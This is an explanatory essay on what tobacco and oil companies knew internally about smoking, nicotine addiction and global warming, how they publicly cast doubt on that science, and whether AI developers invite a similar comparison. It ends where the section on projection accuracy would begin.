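# What tobacco and oil companies knew, how they manufactured doubt, and whether AI developers resemble them

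## The harms, the science and the three claims to test

Tobacco and oil companies sold products that did serious harm, held evidence of that harm, and for decades told the public that the science was unsettled. Historians and journalists have reconstructed much of this from internal company memos, reports and letters that came out through leaks, press investigations and lawsuits. Other industries, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI), now face comparisons with tobacco and oil companies.

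Smoking causes lung cancer and several other cancers, chronic bronchitis, and disease of the heart and blood vessels. In the foreword to the Royal College of Physicians' *Forty Fatal Years* (2002), the College's president put British deaths from cigarettes over the previous forty years at more than five million. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. Humans have caused almost all the warming since the late nineteenth century (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, 2023). How far a company can fairly be held responsible depends on when outside scientists established these facts.

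### Smoking and disease, 1950 to 1964

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that yearly deaths from it in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some physicians attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, road tar, factory smoke or cigarettes. German studies in 1939 and 1943 had compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people without cancer, but English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

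Five case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared within nine months in 1950. A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, two London medical statisticians, asked twenty hospitals to notify them of cancer patients. Four hospital social workers put a set list of questions to 709 patients with lung cancer. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who had another disease, usually in the same hospital. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. Among the smokers, 26.0% of the men with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

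An interviewer who knows the diagnosis may press a cancer patient harder about tobacco. Doll and Hill checked for this with 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Their recorded smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs had not shaped the answers. Patients had started smoking before they fell ill, so the disease could not have caused the habit, and Doll and Hill could think of no common cause. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. They acknowledged that inhaling seemed to make no difference, and that the only cancer-causing substance chemists had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticide.

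*When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) uses later statistical methods to estimate that smokers in this study had 14 times the risk of people who had never smoked. The estimate for the largest American study of 1950, by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, is nearly 7 times. Doctors and scientists still resisted the conclusion, which Thun attributes to most of them being smokers. Doll and Hill smoked too, and had expected road tar and exhaust fumes to be more likely causes. An executive who called the link unproven in 1951 therefore held a view shared by much of the medical profession.

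That changed over the next few years. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting condensed cigarette smoke on the skin of mice for an average of 71 weeks produced tumours in about half of them. The main weakness of the 1950 studies was that they relied on what sick people remembered, so other researchers recorded the habits of healthy people and then tracked what they died of. Doll and Hill published early results of this kind in June 1954, in *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits*, and the American Cancer Society ran a similar study in the United States. It was still possible that some hidden third factor made people both smoke and fall ill. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that such a factor would have to be as strongly tied to lung cancer as smoking was, and that scores of studies had found nothing close (Alberg,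 Shopland and Cummings, 2014, *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*).

Official and professional bodies began issuing conclusions about smoking in 1957. The conclusions in the table come from Alberg and colleagues, except Burney's, which comes from the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

| Date | Who | Verdict on smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| June 1957 | Medical Research Council, UK | Cause and effect is the most reasonable reading |
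| 12 June 1957 | Leroy Burney, US Surgeon General | The evidence points to a causal relationship |
| 1958 | Study Group on Smoking and Health, US | A cause beyond reasonable doubt, for one common type of lung cancer |
| 1959 | Cornfield and five co-authors | The evidence supports causation and sits badly with rival hypotheses |
| 7 March 1962 | Royal College of Physicians, UK | An important cause |
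| 11 January 1964 | Advisory Committee to the US Surgeon General | A cause in men; the thinner data for women point the same way |

In its 1962 report, a committee of Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered eight other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer, including alcohol, car exhausts and an inherited taste for smoking. It judged that none fitted the facts as well as the explanation that smoking causes the disease. It also listed the awkward facts, including that most smokers never get lung cancer and that nobody had yet given an animal lung cancer by making it breathe cigarette smoke.

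The American report of 1964, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, had the strongest claim to impartiality. The Surgeon General let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, nominate committee members alongside medical bodies, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a position. According to Alberg and colleagues, the industry had recommended two of the ten members. Before reviewing more than 7,000 articles, the committee decided to judge causation by whether an association was consistent, strong, specific, in the right order in time, and coherent with other knowledge. It estimated that average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. It was more cautious about nicotine, and called smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. In the acknowledgments, the committee thanked six cigarette manufacturers and the scientific director of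 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) for their help. US cigarette makers had set up the TIRC in 1954 to fund research and speak on smoking and health, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. After January 1964, no large American manufacturer could claim not to know what the scientists had concluded.

### Fossil fuels and climate, the 1950s to 1990

Researchers found the harm from smoking by looking for the cause of deaths that had already occurred, whereas physicists could calculate that extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet long before they could confirm it with temperature measurements.

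- **1957.** Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, described the burning of fossil fuels as a vast geophysical experiment that nobody could repeat.
- **1958.** Charles David Keeling began continuous measurement of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Within a few years he could show that the concentration was rising.
- **1965.** Science advisers to President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide might rise by about a quarter by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate noticeably.
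- **1970.** This is the year of the earliest academic or government projection among those that Supran and colleagues set beside the oil industry's.
- **1979.** A US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.
- **1988.** James Hansen of NASA presented warming projections to the US Congress. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for them.
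- **1990.** The IPCC published its first report.

Researchers have since graded the old projections with a skill score, which measures how much closer a forecast came to the actual outcome than a forecast of no change would have. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one less accurate than the no-change forecast scores below zero. Hansen's three 1988 scenarios scored between 38% and 66%, so the public science of that year was already useful, if rough.

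The IPCC was more guarded in 1990 than the Surgeon General's committee had been in 1964. It was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases, and it projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions went unchecked. But the warming so far was no larger than natural variation might produce, and the IPCC did not expect unequivocal detection of the human effect for a decade or more. An oil company that stressed the uncertainty about detection in 1990 was repeating published science, but one that did so ten or fifteen years later was contradicting it.

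### Three claims in one charge

Critics often say that tobacco and oil companies knew their products caused harm, misled the public, and delayed laws by doing so. These are three separate claims, and documents that settle one may be irrelevant to another.

Showing that a company knew requires dated evidence from inside it. Foreknowledge here means evidence of a product's harm that a company held internally before it admitted the harm in public. It counts even if outside scientists had the same evidence, because neither industry needed secret science. Supran and colleagues (two of whom have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies) conclude that Exxon's scientists knew as much as academic and government scientists did, not that they knew more. Five of the twelve company documents in which they found warming projections were papers in peer-reviewed journals. They also report that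 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the US oil and gas industry, was aware of possible human-caused warming from at least the 1950s, though being aware of a possibility is much less than having a numerical projection.

To show that a company misled people, you have to compare its public statements with what its own staff believed at the time. A company can know of a harm without misleading anyone if it publishes what it knows and warns people. It can also spread doubt without having investigated the harm, which is reckless but is not concealment. Manufactured doubt is paid work to make a scientific finding look less certain than researchers in the field, or the company itself, think it is. Proving it requires evidence of a payment or an instruction, as well as of a false impression. Sincere doubt, which was common in the 1950s, does not count.

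The claim about delay is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the companies' efforts. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965 and put health warnings on packets in 1971 (Berridge, 2007, *Medicine and the Public*), fifteen and twenty-one years after Doll and Hill's first paper. The whole interval can't simply be attributed to the industry, because British ministers had their own reasons to go slowly. Tobacco brought in 14% of tax revenue, the Treasury feared what would happen if people stopped smoking, and the Cabinet softened the first ministerial statement, according to a chapter in the Royal College of Physicians booklet by David Pollock, a former director of the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. Berridge adds that politicians doubted whether they should advise voters against an accepted habit. The industry was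 also active in those years. The companies saw the 1957 statement before its release and had a detailed reply ready for the same day. Memos alone cannot establish how much of the delay each cause produced.

### What it means for a company to know

"Exxon knew" and "the tobacco companies knew" can mean at least three things, and arguments about both industries often slide from one to another.

In the weakest sense, a company knew something if a scientist on its staff wrote it down. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) notes that tobacco companies still maintained in 1999 that the health hazards of smoking were not proven, although some of their own scientists privately thought otherwise. This establishes that the knowledge existed inside the companies but leaves open whether anyone with authority shared it, since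 large firms employ people who disagree.

A stronger sense of "knew" is that managers were told. In 1982 Exxon's research and engineering company prepared a briefing on the greenhouse effect that included a graph of projected warming. It marked the briefing as proprietary and circulated it widely to Exxon management, so the company's leaders could no longer say that the matter had stayed in the laboratory. Even so, managers could have received the briefing without believing it.

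In the strongest sense of "knew", the company acted on the finding. A cigarette maker that pays chemists to take a suspected carcinogen out of its smoke, or an oil company that designs a coastal plant for higher seas, is spending money on the assumption that the science is right. Such conduct is harder to explain away than a memo, but it still needs careful interpretation. The chief executives who founded the TIRC in 1954 were acting on the cancer research, but because it threatened sales, they would have had to respond whether or not they believed it.

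### Why AI developers

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Like tobacco and oil companies, these developers are best placed to see what their products do, earn more the faster they sell them, and lobby on the rules that would govern them. The comparison is disputed because many of them warn of the danger themselves, in speeches, open letters and system cards, which are the reports a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. Cigarette makers told smokers that the harm was unproven, whereas some heads of AI companies tell the public that their technology could be catastrophic. On one view, these warnings defeat the charge of foreknowledge, which requires a gap between what a company knows and what it admits. On another, a company can warn about the future in general while staying silent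 about a particular test result or incident, or while lobbying against a particular bill, so the gap has to be looked for in those particulars. The AI case also has no fixed reference point like the US Surgeon General's report of January 1964. Some of the harms that developers warn of are forecasts, and scientists outside the companies disagree about how likely they are, so it is harder to say what a developer ought to have known and by when.

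## What tobacco companies knew about smoking and disease

In 1953 a chemist at an American cigarette company wrote privately that the evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. Ten years later a lawyer at another company wrote that nicotine was addictive. The industry publicly denied both for at least another thirty years. The gap between private and public knowledge was wider for nicotine, because the companies had research on it that outsiders lacked, while outside researchers had published most of the evidence on cancer.

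### Lung cancer

In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, reviewed 78 scientific papers on smoking and cancer. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. He thought animal tests were inconclusive but indicated that tobacco probably contained carcinogens (substances that cause cancer). An outsider with a good medical library could have written much the same review. The findings had also reached the general press. In Time's *Beyond Any Doubt* that year, the chest surgeon Alton Ochsner said that Wynder and Graham's mouse experiments had proved that tobacco tar contained a cancer-causing agent.

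Teague later became Reynolds's director of research and development, but in 1953 he was a new recruit, and his survey is evidence of what one chemist thought. Executives may have believed their own denials then. Edwin Jacob, a lawyer who represented the industry, recalled that many officials expected the cancer claims to prove false. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, said in 1953 that nobody had traced a single case of lung cancer to tobacco. In a January 1954 newspaper advertisement addressed to smokers, Reynolds and four other companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health.

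By 1956, three years after Teague's survey, another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, had found several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons in Camel smoke in the company's own laboratory. These compounds form when organic matter burns, and some of them cause tumours in animals. Rodgman wrote that year that the company needed a way to remove all or nearly all of them. In July 1957 Reynolds and the other companies issued a press release through the TIRC disputing the Surgeon General's report that benzpyrene, a hydrocarbon of the same family, was present in cigarette smoke. They also claimed that scientists had generally concluded it could not cause cancer in smokers.

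Rodgman went further in a 1962 report on the "smoking and health problem". He called the evidence against smoking overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant. He also wrote that the research department had left much of its data unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material the company might patent. The next year Reynolds wrote to an elementary school teacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease. Rodgman's reports are better evidence than Teague's survey of what Reynolds already knew, because they describe the company's own experiments and give its reasons for not publishing them.

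Staff at other companies were reaching similar conclusions. In 1958 a scientist at British American Tobacco (BAT) reported that all but one of the leading researchers he had met on a tour of the United States and Canada, some of whom worked for the industry, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. A 1961 Liggett and Myers memorandum listed the active materials in cigarette tobacco as cancer-causing, cancer-promoting and poisonous. But Lewis Gruber, the chairman of Lorillard, told stockholders in 1959 that he believed in the innocence of the company's products.

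Helmut Wakeham, a physical chemist who became Philip Morris's research director in 1960, presented the evidence to the company's managers. According to Richard Kluger's *Ashes to Ashes*, he ran a monthly seminar for senior staff that the company's president, Joseph Cullman, usually attended. In a memo to the research and development committee on 15 November 1961, Wakeham reported that his laboratory had confirmed at least trace amounts of 42 compounds in cigarette smoke that scientists had identified as carcinogens. He added that smoke seemed better at promoting tumours than at starting them.

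Wakeham proposed research towards what he called a "medically acceptable" cigarette. He expected the company could make a cigarette with less irritation and nicotine within two to five years. Reducing the carcinogens would take seven to ten years, because they occurred in nearly every class of compound in smoke and often in the same classes as the flavour. He hoped at most to cut one particularly bad class of compound.

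Four months before the memo, the Tobacco Institute had announced that recent research weakened the claim that smoking was a major contributor to lung cancer. In 1962 Cullman told Philip Morris shareholders that there was no clinical proof of the theory, a phrase Kluger calls calculated wordplay. In September 1963 an unnamed Philip Morris official boasted to *Business Week* that if anyone found a cancer-causing element in smoke, the company could remove it by the next day. Two years earlier, Wakeham had told the company that smoke contained dozens of them and that reducing them might take a decade.

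In 1988, after the memo came out in a liability trial, Philip Morris's lawyers argued that Wakeham had listed substances that cause cancer in animals and had never stated a belief that they did so in people. They added that it was no secret that smoke contained minute amounts of them. Both points are fair, but Kluger asks why Wakeham would then have urged a major research programme to get rid of the substances. One possible answer is that a cigarette with a better reputation would sell, whatever its makers believed. But Wakeham also advised top management in 1963 that emphysema and bronchitis might bring the industry greater trouble than lung cancer, and he did not dispute the link between smoking and any of these diseases. That November, Cullman told *The New York Times* that he did not think the present product would prove to be a major health hazard.

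In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), a federal racketeering case against the tobacco companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had internally recognised the growing evidence linking smoking to disease before 1964, although scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The lack of consensus did not excuse the companies' denials of particular findings, such as the carcinogens that Wakeham's laboratory had confirmed.

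Tobacco companies kept denying that smoking causes disease after the Surgeon General's committee concluded in January 1964 that it causes lung cancer. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a December 1969 memo to R.D. Carpenter, a Lorillard scientist. The memo's writer had met a Reynolds researcher who mentioned producing emphysema in rats with the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes. Seven years later, Reynolds wrote to a man whose father had cancer that cigarettes had been "unfairly blamed". Philip Morris had known since the 1960s that smoke contained radioactive polonium. Outside scientists had also published on it, but the company's internal papers include advice to avoid public attention for fear of "waking a sleeping giant", according to *Polonium and Lung Cancer*. In 1998, Philip Morris chairman Geoffrey Bible was asked whether anyone had died from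 smoking and replied that he did not know.

### Nicotine and addiction

In the 1950s and early 1960s, doctors and journalists had no settled view on whether smoking was addictive. *The Reader's Digest* said in 1954 that tobacco was habit-forming only in the way that three meals a day are. Meanwhile, BAT had nicotine research from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contract research organisation, under the name Project Hippo.

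In 1963 the Surgeon General's advisory committee was preparing its report and had asked the industry for relevant information. On 3 July Addison Yeaman, general counsel of BAT's American subsidiary Brown & Williamson, cabled that submitting the Battelle work to the Surgeon General was "undesirable". *Act I, Scene 3*, by the American public television programme Frontline, reproduces the cable and reports that Yeaman and others at BAT decided to withhold the studies. That November the Tobacco Institute told the press that the industry was on a crusade for research into smoking and health.

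Yeaman explained his thinking in an internal memo of 17 July 1963, excerpted at length in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. He quoted the Battelle researchers, who had compared nicotine with new tranquillisers and found that it strengthened the body's hormonal response to stress and helped to regulate body weight, without some of the tranquillisers' side effects. Yeaman himself added, "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," and said that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug.

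Many accounts, including Frontline's commentary, also treat the next part of the memo, a list of harms that begins with lung cancer, as an admission. But Yeaman introduced the list as what he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would find, and wrote that the company challenged those charges. He gave his own view of cancer in another passage. He hoped research would clear tobacco smoke, but thought the odds were "greatly against success" and that some combination of the smoke's constituents would probably turn out to favour cancer. He recommended that the industry voluntarily print a mild warning on packets. The companies printed no warning until Congress required one in 1965.

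Nobody knows whether the Battelle studies would have changed the 1964 report, which classed smoking as a habituation rather than an addiction. The passages Yeaman quoted are about stress and weight, and the committee's conclusion depended partly on its definition of addiction. But the committee never got to consider the studies, and no Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive until 1988.

According to *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), staff at Brown & Williamson and BAT studied and commented on the pharmacology of nicotine from 1962 to 1984. Journalists and campaigners have published other extracts from company documents in Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, WhyQuit, SourceWatch's *Future Consumer Reaction to Nicotine*, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco's Search for Stronger Nicotine*, and a trial report in the Minnesota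 Daily. Lawyers and campaigners chose these passages from a huge archive because they were damaging, so they are not a fair sample of what staff wrote. They do show that people at several companies discussed nicotine over many years.

| Date | Who wrote or spoke | What they wrote or said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | A Brown & Williamson researcher, to a BAT official | Sales probably rise with nicotine level; the company is breeding tobacco to give any level it wants | Multinational Monitor |
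| 1972 | A senior Reynolds executive | Nine confidential pages on the "crucial role of nicotine" in the business | WhyQuit |
| 1978 | A participant in a meeting at the Council for Tobacco Research | A drug that blocked nicotine's effects would put tobacco companies out of business | Minnesota Daily |
| August 1978 | H.D. Steele, Brown & Williamson | Very few consumers know that nicotine is addictive and a poison | SourceWatch |
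| August 1979 | BAT scientists | They are looking for a "socially acceptable addictive product" | Los Angeles Times |
| April 1980 | Robin Crellin, who led a BAT research team | BAT should see itself as a drug company | Los Angeles Times |

Reynolds also knew that many smokers did not consider smoking an addiction. When it surveyed smokers in 1982, 52% called smoking a habit and 25% called it an addiction. At a congressional hearing in 1994, the heads of tobacco companies testified one after another that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* sets their answers beside Yeaman's memo. One witness, Thomas Sandefur, ran Brown & Williamson, the company for which Yeaman had written the memo.

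### "Everyone knew" and "nobody had proof"

Smokers who sued the tobacco companies claimed that the companies had failed to warn them and had concealed the danger. The companies argued in their defence that the public had always known smoking was risky, so smokers had accepted the risk. They also argued that the science was unsettled, so the companies could not have known that smoking caused disease.

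Yeaman had anticipated the first argument in his 1963 memo. The law then recognised a defence called assumption of risk, under which a person who knowingly accepts a danger cannot recover damages for it. Yeaman expected the Surgeon General's report to guarantee that defence in future cases, provided the companies printed a warning. He was less sure about older cases, where he thought a jury might decide that the buyer had been careless but that the seller had "lulled" him.

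In 1984 the industry's law firms set up a committee to develop this kind of defence. The committee recruited historians to testify that Americans had long known about the dangers of smoking, and paid for searches of newspapers, novels and songs for hostile references to cigarettes. The lawyers gave the historians many of these materials, and in 1985 decided to remove markings that would have let opponents trace one set of them to a trade association. They dropped Robert Sobel, the only consultant who had published a book on the history of cigarettes, because some of his findings conflicted with their case.

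At least 18 historians testified for the companies in 27 cases, most of them between 1997 and 2003. They cited press coverage, school textbooks, opinion polls and film scenes in which characters called cigarettes "coffin nails". Most would not use the companies' internal documents, saying they were studying what the public could see. That is a defensible choice for a historian of public opinion, but cigarette advertisements and the industry's denials were also public, and several witnesses dismissed them as unimportant.

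The defence has some merit. Stephen Ambrose, one of the historians, counted 900 newspaper articles on smoking and health over the twentieth century. In 1957 Surgeon General Burney told Congress that press and broadcast coverage had informed the public. By 1985 about 85% of smokers believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

Polls from the 1950s and 1960s do not support the claim that everyone already understood the harm. Defence witnesses often cited a 1954 Gallup poll in which about 90% of people had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. In January of that year, however, only 41% told Gallup that they thought smoking was one of the causes. In 1966, 45% of smokers answered that cigarettes definitely or probably did not cause lung cancer, or that they did not know. In the same survey, two-thirds of the women who smoked and 55% of the men agreed that the industry itself would have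 to admit the harm before people were convinced. The Gallup Organization called one historian's use of its polls misleading. *The Changing Public Image of Smoking in the United States* (Cummings and Proctor, 2014) credits the Surgeon General's reports with helping to improve public understanding after 1964.

The companies can consistently argue that smokers knew the danger and that the evidence for it was weak only if "knew" means that smokers had heard warnings. But a smoker in 1955 who had heard doctors warn that cigarettes might cause cancer had also heard the manufacturers deny it, and so had not knowingly accepted an established danger. If "knew" means that smokers understood that cigarettes cause lung cancer, then the evidence was good enough for the public to rely on, and companies with their own chemists could hardly claim that it was too weak for them.

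Defence witnesses tried to reconcile the two parts by separating common knowledge from scientific knowledge, but they disagreed about which comes first. Glen May testified that scientists have to be convinced before a finding becomes common knowledge, which would mean the public could not have known before the scientists did. Joan Hoff testified that common knowledge can come before scientific knowledge, and gave the example of chicken soup as a cold remedy. Her version makes the defence consistent, but the knowledge it attributes to smokers is closer to folklore than to an understanding of the risk.

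The defence is even weaker for nicotine. Michael Schaller, another of the historians, testified that information about smoking's addictive potential had been widely communicated since the late nineteenth century. But Steele had told Brown & Williamson in 1978 that very few consumers were aware of it. A jury that accepted Schaller's account would have to believe that ordinary smokers had understood for decades that smoking was addictive, while the heads of the companies still doubted it in 1994.

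Some courts have accepted that the dangers were common knowledge. South Korea's Supreme Court held that the companies did not need to give further warnings because smokers and the public already knew that cigarettes could cause disease. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that long-term smokers often start as children, who may not grasp the danger, and that addiction limits their freedom to act on what they learn later. In the American racketeering case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) argued that the companies could not escape liability for a scheme to defraud by claiming that the public had not been deceived.

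## What oil companies knew about global warming

Outside scientists began telling the oil industry about carbon dioxide in the 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s Exxon (which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil) had climate researchers of its own. Brown & Williamson had held nicotine research that the Surgeon General's committee never saw, but the oil companies had no comparable store of private findings. Their scientists read the same journals as academics, used similar models and published some of their own results. The internal documents are therefore most useful for showing when managers first heard about the problem and how sure their own staff were.

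### What outsiders told the industry

In 1954, scientists at the California Institute of Technology sent API a research proposal on carbon isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. They told API privately that fossil fuels were probably causing carbon dioxide to build up in the air, according to the historian Benjamin Franta in *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured*. That year one of them, Samuel Epstein, also sought money for the early work of Charles David Keeling, who later tracked the rise of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa. Epstein applied to the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation, which car and oil companies had created in 1953, and linked the work to the smog over Los Angeles, according to the American Institute of Physics. The news site Common Dreams quotes his warning that a change in carbon dioxide "may ultimately prove of considerable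 significance to civilization". The foundation paid $13,814 for Keeling's research. DeSmog's *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (2024) made the industry's connection to the research public.

This is weak evidence that the industry knew about global warming in 1954. Epstein was asking for money, he wrote only of possible consequences, and nobody had yet measured a steady rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide.

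Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped create the hydrogen bomb, gave a much plainer warning in November 1959, when the oil industry celebrated its hundredth birthday at Columbia University. Franta's *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry* describes the event. Teller told executives that the build-up of carbon dioxide would bring serious warming by the end of the century, and he urged them to replace fossil fuels. In 1965, shortly after President Johnson's science advisers issued their warning, API's head, F. N. Ikard, passed it on to the industry's leaders. He told them that "an alternative nonpolluting means of powering automobiles, buses, and trucks" would probably become a national necessity. Three years later, API's pollution consultants advised it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's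 Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*.

Ikard's speech is the most important evidence of what the industry knew. Executives could have ignored a grant application or a guest lecturer, but Ikard was the industry's own spokesman. The Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns for polluting companies to pay for climate damage, supported the research for Franta's *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018). But readers can check the paper's two main pieces of evidence, because Teller's lecture appeared in a book in 1960 and API printed Ikard's speech.

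Franta found a policy booklet from August 1980, fifteen years after Ikard's speech, in which API publicly acknowledged that fossil fuels could cause global warming. But the booklet added that carbon dioxide was in itself harmless.

The evidence for other industries is uneven. Supran and colleagues say the coal industry was aware of global warming by the 1960s, and electric utilities, General Motors and Ford by the 1970s. They give each of these only a phrase, citing a HuffPost article for coal, an E&E News report for the carmakers, and papers from the Energy and Policy Institute for the utilities.

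The French company Total published an article on air pollution and climate in its own magazine in 1971. The writer called the expected warming "quite worrying" and forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million (ppm) around 2010. The concentration passed that level in 2013. Total was not hiding the danger in 1971, although few motorists probably read the magazine.

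Shell's planners wrote confidential scenarios in 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony to Congress and twelve years after Exxon's managers had heard much the same science. In one, emissions peaked around 2000 and carbon dioxide levelled off at 400 ppm. In another, emissions kept rising, the sea rose by at least 30 centimetres, and so many refugees crossed borders that "civilization could prove a fragile thing". The document is good evidence that Shell took this possibility seriously but weaker evidence that Shell expected it, because planners write scenarios to explore what might happen. Franta, however, treats the scenarios as a prediction that only an immediate move away from fossil fuels would prevent catastrophe.

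### Exxon's briefings, 1977 to 1982

James Black, a scientific adviser in Exxon's products research division, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect in July 1977, using slides and no prepared text. Historians quote *The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978), the written version of an updated talk from May 1978, which he dictated for people who had missed the first one. His wording to the committee may have differed.

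Black said that his information came from recent publications and from talks with leading researchers. He took two forecasts of fuel use from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the lower one, fossil fuel use grew by 2% a year until 2025 and then declined, and carbon dioxide levelled off after about a century at twice its 1850 level. Exxon's own planners had a similar forecast. In the higher one, carbon dioxide reached four to five times the 1850 level by 2075 and was still climbing. He estimated the warming with a model by the climate scientists Manabe and Wetherald. In that model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed most of the Earth by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by considerably more.

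Black also spent much of the talk on doubts. Some biologists argued that clearing forests had released as much carbon dioxide as fossil fuels had. The models represented clouds and oceans crudely, and the warming so far was too small to distinguish from natural variation. But he warned that better knowledge might make the predictions more severe. He reported the view that people had five to ten years before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

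Exxon responded with research. Garvey, a chemical engineer the company hired in July 1978 to work on greenhouse gases, told Congress that Exxon had made a significant research effort (Garvey, 2019). In a December 1978 letter, Exxon staff proposed a "highly visible" set of programmes that would use the company's tankers and drilling ships to measure how the ocean takes up carbon dioxide (Exxon, 1978).

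In 1979 Steve Knisely, a summer employee at Exxon, calculated that the world could burn only about 20% of its recoverable fossil fuel before atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. He estimated that holding it at 440 ppm, which he assumed was fairly safe, would require other energy sources to supply half the world's energy by 2010. He expected noticeable warming around 2010, when he thought the concentration would reach 400 ppm. Franta calls his predictions remarkably accurate, but Knisely also thought that melting ice caps might set off more earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. Two years later Exxon's research company considered removing carbon dioxide from flue gases. Its staff judged the cost "exorbitant", which left conservation and renewable energy as the only options that might make sense.

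By 1982 Exxon had a climate modelling group. That September Roger Cohen, who directed one of the company's research laboratories, wrote to its head office that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged". The consensus estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was the same as the Charney panel's in 1979. Cohen then discussed an objection by Reginald Newell, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had argued that extra heat at the equator would mostly evaporate water instead of raising temperatures, which might greatly reduce global warming. Cohen's colleagues put this mechanism into a simple climate model. It limited warming at the equator, but the poles warmed more to compensate, and the global average stayed within the consensus range. The letter is strong evidence of what Exxon's scientists believed, because they had tested and rejected an objection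 that would have suited their employer.

The primer that Exxon circulated to its managers in November 1982, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982), was more cautious about action. Managers could use it in discussions with outsiders but were told not to distribute it. The primer estimated that carbon dioxide would double around 2090 and that this would warm the Earth by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It reported no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun, and expected none before 1995. It stated that mitigation would require major reductions in fossil fuel burning, and that some scientists feared the effects might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure them. Exxon's staff nevertheless concluded that large changes in energy use would be premature, because serious problems were unlikely before the late twenty-first century and the economic cost would be severe.

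### The caveats in the documents

Massachusetts has sued ExxonMobil for deceiving the public about climate change, and its complaint quotes many of these papers. In *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* (December 2020), a lawyer for the company listed passages from seven of the papers that the state had left out.

One of Anderson's complaints is plainly justified. The state had cited a 1980 Exxon forecast as likening the effects of warming to "nuclear holocaust or world famine". The forecast reported a workshop's view that the problem was *not* as significant as either, and that society could adapt. Anderson also points out that Knisely was an intern who thought too little was known to recommend a major change in energy use.

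In another case, the state and the lawyer quoted different parts of a 1981 memo by Cohen. The state quoted his warning that the effects might be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of humanity. Anderson quotes his best guess that effects in 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic". That guess is only about 2030, so it does not contradict his warning about what might happen later.

Anderson's use of the 1982 letter is less fair. He quotes Cohen's remark that the consensus was "not unanimous" but leaves out the next two paragraphs, in which Cohen described Newell's objection and reported that Exxon's own model had not supported it.

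People tend to recall more certainty than the documents show. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that a former Exxon scientist had recently said global warming "was no longer speculative" by the late 1970s. But Knisely wrote in 1979 that the quantitative effect was "very speculative" because the data were weak. By 1982 Cohen was much more confident. The papers support a narrower claim than critics often make. Exxon's staff told managers that substantial warming was likely if fossil fuel use kept growing, that it would probably become detectable around 2000, and that the worst effects would come several decades later.

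### How accurate the projections were

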